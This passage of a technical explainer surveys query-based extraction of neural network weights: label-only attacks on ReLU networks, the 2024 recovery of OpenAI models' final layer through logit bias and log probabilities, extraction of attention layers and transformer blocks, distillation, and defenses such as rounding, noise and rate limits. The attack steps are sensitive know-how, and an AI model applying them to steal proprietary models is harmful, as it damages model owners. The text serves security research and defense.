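| (1.5, 2) to (−0.5, 0) | B and C | x₂ − x₁ = 0.5 |

The boundary is straight while the same neurons stay active, because g is linear there, and it bends where a neuron switches and changes the slopes of g. The corners at (1/6, −2/3) and (1.5, 2) both lie on A's crease. The line through them is 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, which gives the signature (1, −0.5) and the bias −0.5, the same values the attacker found earlier from scores. The other two corners lie on C's crease.

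With only two inputs, an attacker couldn't tell which corners come from the same neuron, because any two points lie on some line. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface of flat panels that meet along edges. Two edges made by the same first-layer neuron lie in one plane, which unrelated edges almost never do, so an attacker can group the edges by neuron and compute a signature from each group.

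As with Lowd and Meek's spam filter, an attacker who sees only labels can't recover the overall scale of the scores. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore count a copy as functionally equivalent if its score is c times the original's on every input, for some fixed positive c. Such a copy gives a thief the same labels as the original, but its confidence can be wrong. If the service uses the standard sigmoid function to turn scores into probabilities, a score of 1.5 means 82%, and a doubled score of 3 means 95%. Privacy attacks that rely on the original's confidence would be less effective.

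In this example, labels reveal even less. B's term has to cancel at least the constant 0.5 on the boundary, so B is active along the whole boundary and its crease never touches it. Replacing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) with plain x₁ + x₂ + 1 changes the score at (−2, −2) from 0.5 to 3.5 but doesn't change the label at any point. Neurons like B became central to a dispute about how difficult label-only extraction is.

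### From exponential to polynomial time

Chen, Dong and colleagues gave the first label-only attack that works in theory. They recover, up to a positive factor, the linear function behind each of many flat pieces of the decision boundary. They then guess which neurons are active on each piece and discard the candidate networks that don't fit. For n neurons in k hidden layers, the computing time grows as n × 2^(n² + n + k). That is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers, and about 2²⁷⁸ for sixteen.

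The networks that Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked had up to 100,000 parameters but, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, never more than four hidden neurons, so nearly all of the parameters connected inputs to the first layer. The attack handles only networks with a single output. Chen, Dong and colleagues say the number of queries it needs doubles with each added neuron, while Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues call that number polynomial.

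At EUROCRYPT 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method that takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries. It follows the decision boundary to where it bends, measures the direction of the panels on both sides, and groups the bends by neuron. Like the score-based attacks, it then removes the recovered layer and moves on to the next.

The earlier method found a neuron's sign by comparing changes in the score, so an attacker who can't see the score needs another method. From a bend, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the target neuron is active, it adds to the changes that later layers receive, so the next bend tends to come sooner. By a rough calculation, later neurons should change about 1.4 times as fast on that side, and the team measured about 1.2. The comparison gave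 the correct sign at 82% of bends for the average third-layer neuron and at 59% for the worst one, so the attacker has to take a vote across many bends. If only 55% of the votes are right, reaching 99% confidence takes about 1,000 bends.

The team tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons, and 935,370 parameters. Finding the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours. The method found every sign correctly, although 13 neurons needed a second run.

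The abstract describes this as extracting nearly one million parameters, but the experiment relied heavily on access to the network's internals. The program computed the directions of the panels from the network's own weights instead of from label queries. It attacked each layer using a perfect copy of the earlier layers, and the sign test started from bends that were already known. The 16 hours also exclude grouping the bends, which the team expected to take weeks if done naively. They call the work a proof of concept and leave a full black-box attack to others.

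The help with directions saved a very large number of queries. Measuring a panel's direction takes one binary search per input feature. The estimates in *Normal Alignment* imply roughly 60 queries per feature for each side of a bend, so one bend in a network with 3,072 inputs takes about 370,000 queries. The deeper layers of the CIFAR-10 classifier needed on the order of a million bends, which would take about 370 billion queries to measure.

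### Neurons that hardly ever switch

The polynomial bound assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this assumption fails in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks, 256 neurons wide, on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. When they fed the networks random inputs, the lowest switching probabilities in each layer fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron is inactive on only one input in a billion, an attacker who samples inputs at random needs about a billion of them to see it switch.

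Leaving a dead neuron out of the copy does no harm, but leaving out one that is always active affects every later layer. Ito and colleagues left one always-active neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The error in the tenth layer's signatures fell at first as they used more bends, then leveled off, so more queries would not have removed the error.

They also offer a remedy, which they call cross-layer extraction. An always-active neuron's effect is an ordinary linear term in the next layer, and the attacker can recover it there. Neuron B shows the principle. On the side of the region where only B is active, the boundary's equation is x₁ + x₂ = −0.5. From this the attacker can write the term −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 without ever seeing B switch. The copy

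3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 2 ReLU(x₂) − x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

gives the same label as g on every input.

Ito and colleagues are right that the 2025 bound holds only for networks whose neurons all switch between active and inactive often enough. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-active neurons in their eight-layer network. But the exponential workload applies mainly to an attacker who insists on a perfect copy. If a neuron switches off for only one random input in a billion, a copy that treats it as always active is wrong on at most about that share of random inputs. The error rate may be higher on photographs, because a neuron that never switches off for random noise might still switch off for some photographs.

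### What the attacks of 2026 recovered

Three papers from August and September 2026 deal with steps that the 2025 experiment skipped or simplified. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, speed up the grouping of bends. The 2025 method tests each pair of bends with a slow matrix calculation. They instead compute an approximate signature for each bend and compare the signatures directly. In wide layers, the approximate signature is nearly parallel to the true one. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, against an estimated 847 hours for the old method. For 100,000 bends in the first layer of the 935,370-parameter network, they estimate that the old method would take about 94 years on their hardware, much longer than the "weeks" in the 2025 paper.

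The other two papers improve sign recovery by comparing directions at the bend itself instead of walking along the boundary. At the corner (1/6, −2/3), A's row is (2, −1), and the gradient of g is (5, −4) on the side where A is active and (−1, −1) on the other. Ignoring sign, the cosine of the angle between A's row and the gradient is 0.98 on the active side and 0.32 on the inactive side. The active side's cosine is higher because its gradient includes A's own weights. At (1.5, 2) the two cosines are much closer, at 1.00 and 0.95, so an attacker combines comparisons from many bends.

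*Normal Alignment* reports that the older walking method was right at only 52% to 57% of bends on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, barely better than guessing. Comparing directions raised this to about 70% in the deep layers, and combining that comparison with a system of linear equations found every sign. Using the same equations with the walking method left enough errors that an attacker would still have had to try up to 2⁵² combinations.

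In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo combined all the steps of the attack. Their sign test needs about 50 bends per neuron, which the attacker has usually collected already, so it often takes no extra queries. They also had to remove false neurons, some of which came from flat pieces of the boundary that looked like creases from a middle layer.

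The table shows which results used inside access, with superscripts as in the earlier table.

| Source | Network | Recovered from labels | Time | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025 | 3072-256³-64-10 | All signatures and signs | 24.5 hours, without grouping | Gradients, earlier layers, and known bends for the signs |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026 | 64-64⁴-10 | Signatures of layers 1 and 2, and of 26 of 64 neurons in layer 3 | 10.9 hours | None for the signatures |
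| Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026 | 3072-256³-64-10 | Signatures of layer 1, and of 238 of 256 neurons in layer 2 | 10.5 hours | Gradients, to find the bends |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | Both convolutional layers | 12.7 hours | None |
| *Normal Alignment*, 2026 | 192-64⁸-10 | All 512 signs | 28 minutes | Earlier layers, signatures and panel directions |
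| *Normal Alignment*, 2026 | 64-96³-32-10 | All 320 signs | 39 minutes | Earlier layers and signatures |
| *End-to-End*, 2026 | Four or six hidden layers of 16 | All neurons except dead and almost dead ones | – | None |

Recovering 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer of the 64-64⁴-10 network took 6.6 hours and about 4.9 billion queries. The team explains in a note that it recovered only about 26 to make a practical comparison with the older method, so the attack may be able to recover more. But the experiment did not reach the fourth hidden layer, and nobody has shown a complete label-only extraction of this network.

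The only complete extractions of trained deep networks from labels alone are of networks with 16 neurons per layer. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Those inputs were Gaussian noise, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes. A revised version of the 2025 paper also includes a full black-box extraction, but Ito and colleagues point out that its target was an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

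Results on LeNet-5 suggest that an attacker needs roughly 13 times as many queries when the scores are hidden. Recovering the network's convolutional layers took about 164 million queries with raw scores and 2.1 billion with only labels.

### Rounding the scores

Returning only labels also makes the model less useful to honest customers. A clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor, for example, needs to know how confident the model is. Rounding keeps most of that information. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding on small networks in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course report from MIT. Rounding scores to steps of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ changed them by about one part in ten billion, which no customer would notice. The 2020 attack failed in all nine runs at this setting, after succeeding in eight of nine at the finest setting.

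The defense worked because the 2020 attack takes tiny steps. Suppose the score has a slope of 5 and the service rounds to the nearest 0.01. Moving the input by 0.001 changes the true score by 0.005, but the rounded score changes by 0 or 0.01, so the attacker estimates the slope as 0 or 10. Moving the input by 0.2 changes the true score by 1, and rounding then distorts the estimate by at most 1%. An attacker who knows about the rounding can therefore take longer steps, provided they don't cross a crease. Noman and colleagues built such an attack, and noted that Carlini and colleagues had foreseen this in 2020.

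| Rounding step | Average change to the score | Successful runs, 20-10-1 network | Successful runs, 40-20-1 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

"Success" here means that the copy's average error is below half the average size of the score, which is still far from functional equivalence. On a network with 80 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and about 3,300 parameters, the copy was off by 12% even at the finest rounding. The attack used 7.7 million queries, or about 2,300 per parameter, compared with about 30 per weight for the large one-layer network in 2020. Rounding therefore made the attack require many more queries and produce much worse copies, while barely affecting customers.

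It is unclear how coarse the rounding must be to stop the attack. Noman and colleagues describe rounding in steps of 8 × 10⁻³ as safe, but in a single run on a network with two hidden layers, their own attack succeeded at that setting with an error of 11%. The threshold probably depends on how far apart a network's creases are, since that limits the distance between the attacker's queries. No amount of rounding can remove all the information about the weights while the labels remain correct, because the decision boundary still bends in the same places.

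### Adding noise

An owner could also add a small random number to every score, which Noman and colleagues discuss but don't test. If the noise is fresh for each query and averages zero, the attacker can repeat a query and take the mean. Reducing the noise by a factor of 1,000 takes a million repetitions, which would make an attack that relies on tiny differences impractical. Longer steps help here too, because they change the score by more. In the example with a slope of 5, a step of 0.2 changes the score by 1, so noise of about 0.001 shifts the estimate by only about 0.1%, even without repetition.

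Noise that doesn't average out would be harder to remove, but it would also give honest customers consistently wrong scores. Noman and colleagues warn that this damage is difficult to measure and bound.

### Training neurons to look alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed changing the network and leaving its answers untouched. They presented their method, TraintoDefend, as the first defense designed against this family of attacks. Its aim is to remove the "neuron uniqueness" that the attacks need, as the abstract of *Train to Defend* puts it. During training, the owner adds a penalty for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons:

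total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of squared weight differences)

A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but leaves the network less freedom to fit the data. The owner applies the defense once, during training, so answering queries takes no extra computation. Protecting the first layer alone should be enough, because the attacks must recover it before they can recover the later layers. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

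In November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested six protected networks and found that a measurement across one neuron's crease rarely crosses another's. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, none of the roughly 1.6 million measurements at each step size crossed two first-layer creases. With steps of 0.001, about 1% did. The theory had been that similar neurons would switch at nearly the same inputs, so any measurement across one crease would also cross another and mix the two sets of weights. But two creases can be nearly parallel and still be far enough apart for an attacker to measure each separately.

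The old attack had failed for a different reason. When it sorted measurements by neuron, it accepted two as a match if as few as about ten of their 784 weights agreed. Measurements of similar neurons easily met that standard, and each false match merged two groups. In a protected network with 64 first-layer neurons, all 64 were mixed together. Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the biases and all the weights that both measurements contain. Recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks.

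Their attack used raw scores and stopped after recovering the first layer's signatures, so it didn't produce complete copies. But if the owner protects only the first layer, the later layers lack this defense. Making the neurons even more similar wouldn't help much either, because if two become identical, the attacker can use one recovered signature for both and still get the right function.

About a year earlier, when NC State (2025) announced the defense, Aysu had predicted that people trying to get past security measures "will eventually find a way around them".

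### Watching the queries

Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with rate limits or query audits, because their attack needs so many queries, but they tested neither. A limit of one million queries a day would be generous for most customers. At that rate, the 4.9 billion queries for part of one layer of the 64-64⁴-10 network would take over 13 years with one account, or one day with about 4,900 accounts. The same limit would delay the 2020 attack on a one-layer network by only three days.

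An audit could also look for inputs that no camera would produce, or for thousands of queries within a tiny distance of one another. Accepting only ordinary image files limits the attack more, without any auditing, because the smallest step is then about 0.004 of the full brightness range. That is over a hundred times longer than the steps Wu and colleagues used to separate neighboring creases.

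## Can the method copy a large language model?

A language model restricts an attacker's inputs even more than an image service that accepts only ordinary files, because its input is text. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4). An attacker can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't move a thousandth of the way from one to the other, and so can't make the small changes needed to measure a slope.

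Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network. The attention layer adds to each token's vector a weighted average of information from other tokens. The feed-forward network has one hidden layer and resembles the networks in the earlier attacks. After the last block, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The service converts the logits into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

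Most of these parts interfere with differential querying:

- Attention weights come from a softmax and change smoothly with the input, so an attention layer has no creases.
- Normalization rescales each vector to a standard size before each layer. A common version, RMSNorm, turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). Changing one entry of a vector therefore changes all the others too.
- The feed-forward networks usually use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU in place of ReLU, so they have no creases either.
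- Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so an attacker never sees what one layer contributes by itself.
- The customer receives sampled text. Estimating a probability of 1% to within a hundredth of its value takes about a million samples, and a token with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give similar reasons why the ReLU attacks fail on commercial language models. They add that these models are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted before. Their attack starts from the last layer rather than the first.

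### Finding the width from the outputs

The final matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the hidden vector, the vector that reaches the last layer. The number of columns is the model's width. Take a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, where W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
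|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| Second | (−1, 4) | −1, 4, 3, −5 |
| Third | (1, 5) | 1, 5, 6, −4 |

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two. Any further list will also be a combination of those two, because two hidden numbers determine all four logits. An attacker who keeps querying without finding a third independent list concludes that the width is two.

In a real model, rounding makes every new answer slightly independent of the old ones. So Carlini, Paleka and colleagues compute the singular values of the collected answers, which measure how far the answers extend in each independent direction, and look for the sharpest drop in these values. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop appears after slightly more than 2,048 answers. The method found the width to within one or two for five of six open models, the largest with 65 billion parameters.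 For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same answers also reveal the final matrix, up to a linear transformation. The first two answers, placed side by side as columns, form a matrix with rows (2, −1), (1, 4), (3, 3) and (1, −5). This is W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix G, whose rows are (2, −1) and (1, 4). The attacker can't separate W from G, because the earlier layers could compensate for any invertible G. Similarly, an attacker on an attention layer can't separate Q from K.

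In principle, an attacker could learn more about G. Normalization puts the hidden vectors on a sphere (apart from a fixed rescaling), and the final matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipse. Fitting the ellipse would leave only a rotation or reflection unknown. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), however, the number of queries needed grows roughly as the cube of the width, and the computing time as its sixth power, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a width of 4,096.

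### Getting logits from a commercial service

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. But in early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block a word. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the complete logits.

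Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 8, and the attacker wants the logit of an unlikely token, which is −3. Adding a bias of 20 raises the unlikely token's logit to 17, so it appears in the top five. The log-probabilities are then about −9.0001 for the first token and −0.0001 for the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives −9, and adding back the bias of 20 gives 11, the true gap between the logits. The attacker learns only these gaps, but they are enough to find the model's width.

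Each query can measure four tokens against the most likely one, so measuring a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Finding the width takes fewer, because the attacker needs to measure only slightly more tokens than the width. If the service hides the probabilities but still allows biases, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the probabilities are visible.

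Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same leak in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They found that OpenAI's service could return slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because several machines ran the model. To avoid mixing outputs from different versions, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between those tokens' log-probabilities to identify which version had answered.

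### Results in 2024 and the providers' response

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They extracted the final matrix of two models and estimated the cost of extracting it from the other three.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
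| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did publish an estimate for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurements indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they thought corrupted answers had inflated the number and guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two that many models use.

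This was the first precise extraction of any weights from a commercial transformer, but the final matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, one of the open models tested, it has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million entries, which is 0.4% of the model's parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it and no immediate practical use for the matrix.

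OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Preventing customers from combining biases with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing biases altogether stops it, but some honest customers rely on them. An owner can also disguise the model's width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide by adding columns to the final matrix and feeding them random noise too weak to change the predictions much.

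*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that few services still returned token probabilities by June 2026. It considers a service that returns only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. A complete ranking still reveals the final matrix approximately, because each pair of neighboring tokens in the ranking shows which of two logits is larger. Returning only a short list of the top tokens prevents this.

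### Isolating one attention weight

Research on the inner layers of transformers has progressed quickly in 2026, mostly by giving the attacker much better access. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker can enter any vectors in place of tokens and see a number computed directly from the attention layer's output.

The simplest case is a layer with one attention head (one set of attention weights). Its parameters reduce to a vector v, which gives each token x a value x·v, and a matrix S, which determines how strongly the last token attends to each of the others. The output is the average of these values, weighted by attention.

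If the input is a single token, that token gets all the weight, so the output is just its value. If (1, 0) returns 4 and (0, 1) returns 2, then v is (4, 2). The attacker then enters two tokens, (2, 0) followed by (1, 0), whose values are 8 and 4. If the output is 7, the first token must have three-quarters of the weight. A softmax gives weights in the ratio 3 to 1 when the scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The two tokens differ by (1, 0), so the difference in scores is the top-left entry of S.

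Changing the tokens gives the other entries in the same way. For vectors with d entries, the whole procedure takes d + d² queries and needs no small steps. It has to invert the softmax, so small output errors matter more when one token has nearly all the weight. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that a version of the procedure works with approximate outputs.

### Separating several heads

Real attention layers have many heads, and the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same matrix S, they always assign the same weights, and no query can separate their values. The attacker can still recover the two heads merged into one, which computes the same function. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* for a layer with six heads and vectors of eight entries, to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹.

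Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate the heads by repeating a token. The attacker enters one unusual token followed by m copies of another. More copies dilute the unusual token's weight, at a rate that depends on the head. After subtracting the output for the repeated token alone, the attacker has

R(m) = Σₕ cₕrₕ / (m + rₕ)

where rₕ depends on head h's score for the unusual token and cₕ on its value. With two heads, for which r is 1 and 3 and c is 2 and 1, the results for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1.75, 1.27, 1.00 and 0.83. Without rounding, these four numbers determine all four unknowns, though not which pair belongs to which head. The attacker matches the heads across different inputs by also testing sums of the input vectors. A head's score for the sum has to equal the sum of its separate scores, which a mismatched pair would almost never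 satisfy.

For H heads and vectors of d entries, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 2.1 million for eight heads and 256 entries. When two heads have similar values of r, a tiny error in the output changes the solution a great deal. Kim and Kim did their calculations with 180 digits.

### Curvature in place of creases

Asselineau and colleagues had already extended weight recovery to smooth functions that are nearly straight outside a narrow bend. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, use the bend itself. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σₖ cₖφ(wₖ·x + bₖ), the matrix of second derivatives is

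Σₖ cₖ φ″(wₖ·x + bₖ) wₖwₖᵀ

Neuron k always contributes the same pattern, wₖwₖᵀ, but the amount depends on the input and on which output the attacker measures. By collecting many different mixtures, the attacker can work out the patterns they share, and each pattern gives the direction of one neuron's weights. This would fail with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except on the crease.

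Hasan and Vassilev tested this on small image-classifying transformers. For a layer with 64 inputs, 8,193 queries provided enough second derivatives to recover the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so the weights were recognizable but far from exact. They then fixed these directions, trained the layer's other parameters on its outputs, and put the copied layer into the original classifier. The classifier chose the same label as before on more than 92% of images.

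They state plainly that the attacker needs access to the layer itself, not just to the finished model's answers.

### A complete block

In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, extracted a whole block, including both normalization steps and both residual connections. The attacker enters a sequence of vectors and sees only the block's output vector for the last one. The difficulty is that the feed-forward network receives the output of an attention layer that is itself unknown. The attack deals with this in four stages:

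1. The attacker makes the last vector zero. Every attention score is then zero, so each head simply averages the vectors. Varying the number of copies of another vector reveals the heads' combined effect on values, a single matrix M.
2. The attacker enters one vector at a time. It gets all the attention, so M is enough to calculate exactly what enters the feed-forward network. These inputs and the block's outputs determine the network's weights.
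3. With the feed-forward network known, the attacker works backward from the block's output to the attention layer's output. Entering each sequence a second time with every sign reversed helps to avoid ambiguous solutions. Short sequences then separate the heads.
4. The attacker adjusts all the recovered weights together until the copy's outputs match the block's as closely as possible.

The larger of the two test blocks uses SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward network that multiplies two weighted sums after passing one through SiLU. At low precision, measuring its curvature from small differences would magnify the rounding errors. In stage 2, Zheng and colleagues therefore train a wider network on the observed inputs and outputs, calculate that network's curvature, and use it to find the directions of the original weights. The attack includes some training, but it recovers the original parameters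 up to symmetry.

All 72 test runs succeeded. The largest block had vectors of 256 entries, eight heads and 1,049,088 parameters, and took 268,088 queries in most formats. A ReLU version with 788,224 parameters took 368,432. These attacks needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the large one-layer network in 2020. Query counts overstate the difference because each answer now contains 256 numbers instead of one, so at 0.26 queries per parameter the attacker receives about 65 numbers per parameter.

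| Number format | Largest relative error in the block's output |
|---|---|
| FP64 (64-bit) | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 0.11% |
| BF16 (16-bit, with fewer digits than FP16) | 0.82% |

The 16-bit results matter most because language models usually run in 16 bits or fewer, while earlier query attacks mostly depended on 64-bit arithmetic. BF16 stores only two or three significant digits, so the target's rounding probably accounts for much of the 0.82%. However, the blocks had random weights, and the tests compared outputs on random sequences of five vectors. Zheng and colleagues leave trained models to future work, along with positional encodings, which represent word order in a transformer.

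Lin, Ma and colleagues went beyond a single block in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers* (November 2026). As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the method separates the layers by changing the scale of the inputs, and it allows for a known positional encoding. But the attacker sees the final vector for every token, the experiments used 128-bit arithmetic, and the models were small and synthetic. Extracting several layers at a real language model's precision would require combining the two results, and errors would again accumulate from layer to layer.

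### An imagined model with a trillion parameters

The following figures only illustrate how many queries an attacker would need to copy a large model if they could somehow use the block attack on all of it. The figures are for an imagined model with 10¹² parameters and a width of 16,384.

At 0.26 queries per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take 2.6 × 10¹¹ queries. This estimate is probably too high, because the ratio falls as blocks grow and each answer contains more numbers. A block with 128 heads and a SwiGLU network of 65,536 hidden neurons would have about 4.3 billion parameters, and the default query schedule of Zheng and colleagues would use about 100 million queries to copy it. The model would need about 233 such blocks, for a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁰ queries.

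If each of the 16,384 numbers in an answer supplies one equation, solving for 10¹² unknowns requires at least 10¹² / 16,384 answers, or about 6 × 10⁷, and no known attack comes close to that minimum.

| Assumption | Queries | Time at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 queries per parameter | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | About 710 years |
| Default schedule, applied block by block | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | About 64 years |
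| One equation per output number | 6 × 10⁷ | About two months |

A well-funded attacker could spread the work over many accounts. In the 2024 attack on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, up to 40 million short queries cost $800, or about $20 per million. At that price, even 2.6 × 10¹¹ queries would cost about $5 million. Queries to a larger model would cost more, but the number of queries alone might not stop someone from stealing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

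### What a commercial service doesn't provide

The attacker could not send those queries to a commercial service in the first place, at any price.

| | Attack on a single block | Typical commercial text service |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any vectors within a size limit | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Word order | No positional encoding | Usually part of the model |
| Output | The block's full output vector | Sampled text, sometimes with a few probabilities |
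| Between input and output | One block | The whole stack of blocks |
| Architecture | Known | Usually secret |

An attacker who can enter only tokens can't use most of the tricks in the block attack, such as entering a zero vector, reversing the sign of a sequence or adding two inputs together. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 possible one-token prompts, and the attacker doesn't know which vector the model assigns to any of them.

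Text output is an equally serious obstacle. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 16.6 bits of information, about as much as one 16-bit weight. Determining a trillion such weights from text would take roughly a trillion output tokens even if every token were as informative as possible, and real text is much more predictable. Text is enough to train a new model to imitate the original, but the imitation doesn't determine the original's weights.

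A language model accepts only sequences of tokens as input, which makes a functionally equivalent copy slightly easier to achieve. The copy has to match the original only on those sequences, and may differ on vectors that no text can produce. But no attack so far has used this freedom to recover the inner layers.

Some systems do give outsiders the kind of access these attacks require. In split inference, which Hasan and Vassilev mention, different computers run different parts of a model and pass the intermediate vectors between them. Someone who controlled one of those computers might be able to send chosen vectors to the next part and read what came back.

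## How does training a copy on a model's answers differ?

An attacker can use a model's answers to train a new model, without trying to compute the old one's weights. This is learning-based extraction, and it has three steps:

1. Gather inputs like the ones customers send, such as ordinary photographs. They don't need labels.
2. Send the inputs to the oracle and record its answers.
3. Train a model of any architecture to give the same answers to the same inputs.

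Researchers also call this distillation, and companies use it openly to make smaller versions of their own models. They call the oracle the "teacher" and the copy the "student".

Training needs a measure of how far the copy is from the oracle. Suppose the oracle gives a photograph probabilities of 70.5% for dog, 25.9% for cat and 3.5% for horse, and the copy gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The usual measure, cross-entropy, is

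−(0.705 ln 0.5 + 0.259 ln 0.3 + 0.035 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.86

Its lowest possible value for this photograph is 0.71, which the copy reaches when its probabilities equal the oracle's. Gradient descent adjusts all the copy's weights slightly, thousands of times, to lower the average over many photographs. Jagielski and colleagues first flattened the oracle's probabilities by raising each to the power 1/1.5 and rescaling. That changes these three to about 61%, 31% and 8%, so the less likely classes count for more.

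This procedure never refers to the oracle's weights or creases, and so its requirements are very different from those of differential querying:

| | Differential querying | Learning-based extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any numbers, with tiny steps between them | Natural examples of the task |
| Outputs | Raw scores with many digits, or very many labels | Labels or text are enough, though probabilities help |
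| Architecture | Known, or from a known family | The attacker's choice |
| Data | None | A large collection, usually unlabeled |
| Noise and rounding | Small errors can spoil a weight and grow with depth | Small errors mostly average out |
| Number of queries | Grows with the number of weights | Depends mainly on the task |
| Guarantee | Near-equality wherever recovery succeeds | None beyond the inputs tested |

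Learning tolerates noise better than differential querying, which magnifies rounding errors by dividing by a tiny step. In training, noise only makes the copy's targets slightly wrong.

### A labeler with 193 million parameters

Jagielski and colleagues tested learning-based extraction on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its owners had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had the photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, but queried the oracle for labels instead of using the ones supplied. The table gives results for the larger of two copies. An answer counts as correct if the right class is among the model's top five.

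| Source of the labels | 130,000 images | 1.3 million images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.5% | 93.7% |
| The oracle | 84.8% | 94.3% |

The oracle itself scored 97.2%. Its labels were slightly better for training than ImageNet's own, but the copy still scored about three points below the oracle. The attacker mainly saved the work of labeling, which would matter more for a task that has no public labels. Hiding all but the oracle's five highest probabilities barely changed the accuracy of the copy trained on 130,000 images, which scored 85.0% instead of 84.8%.

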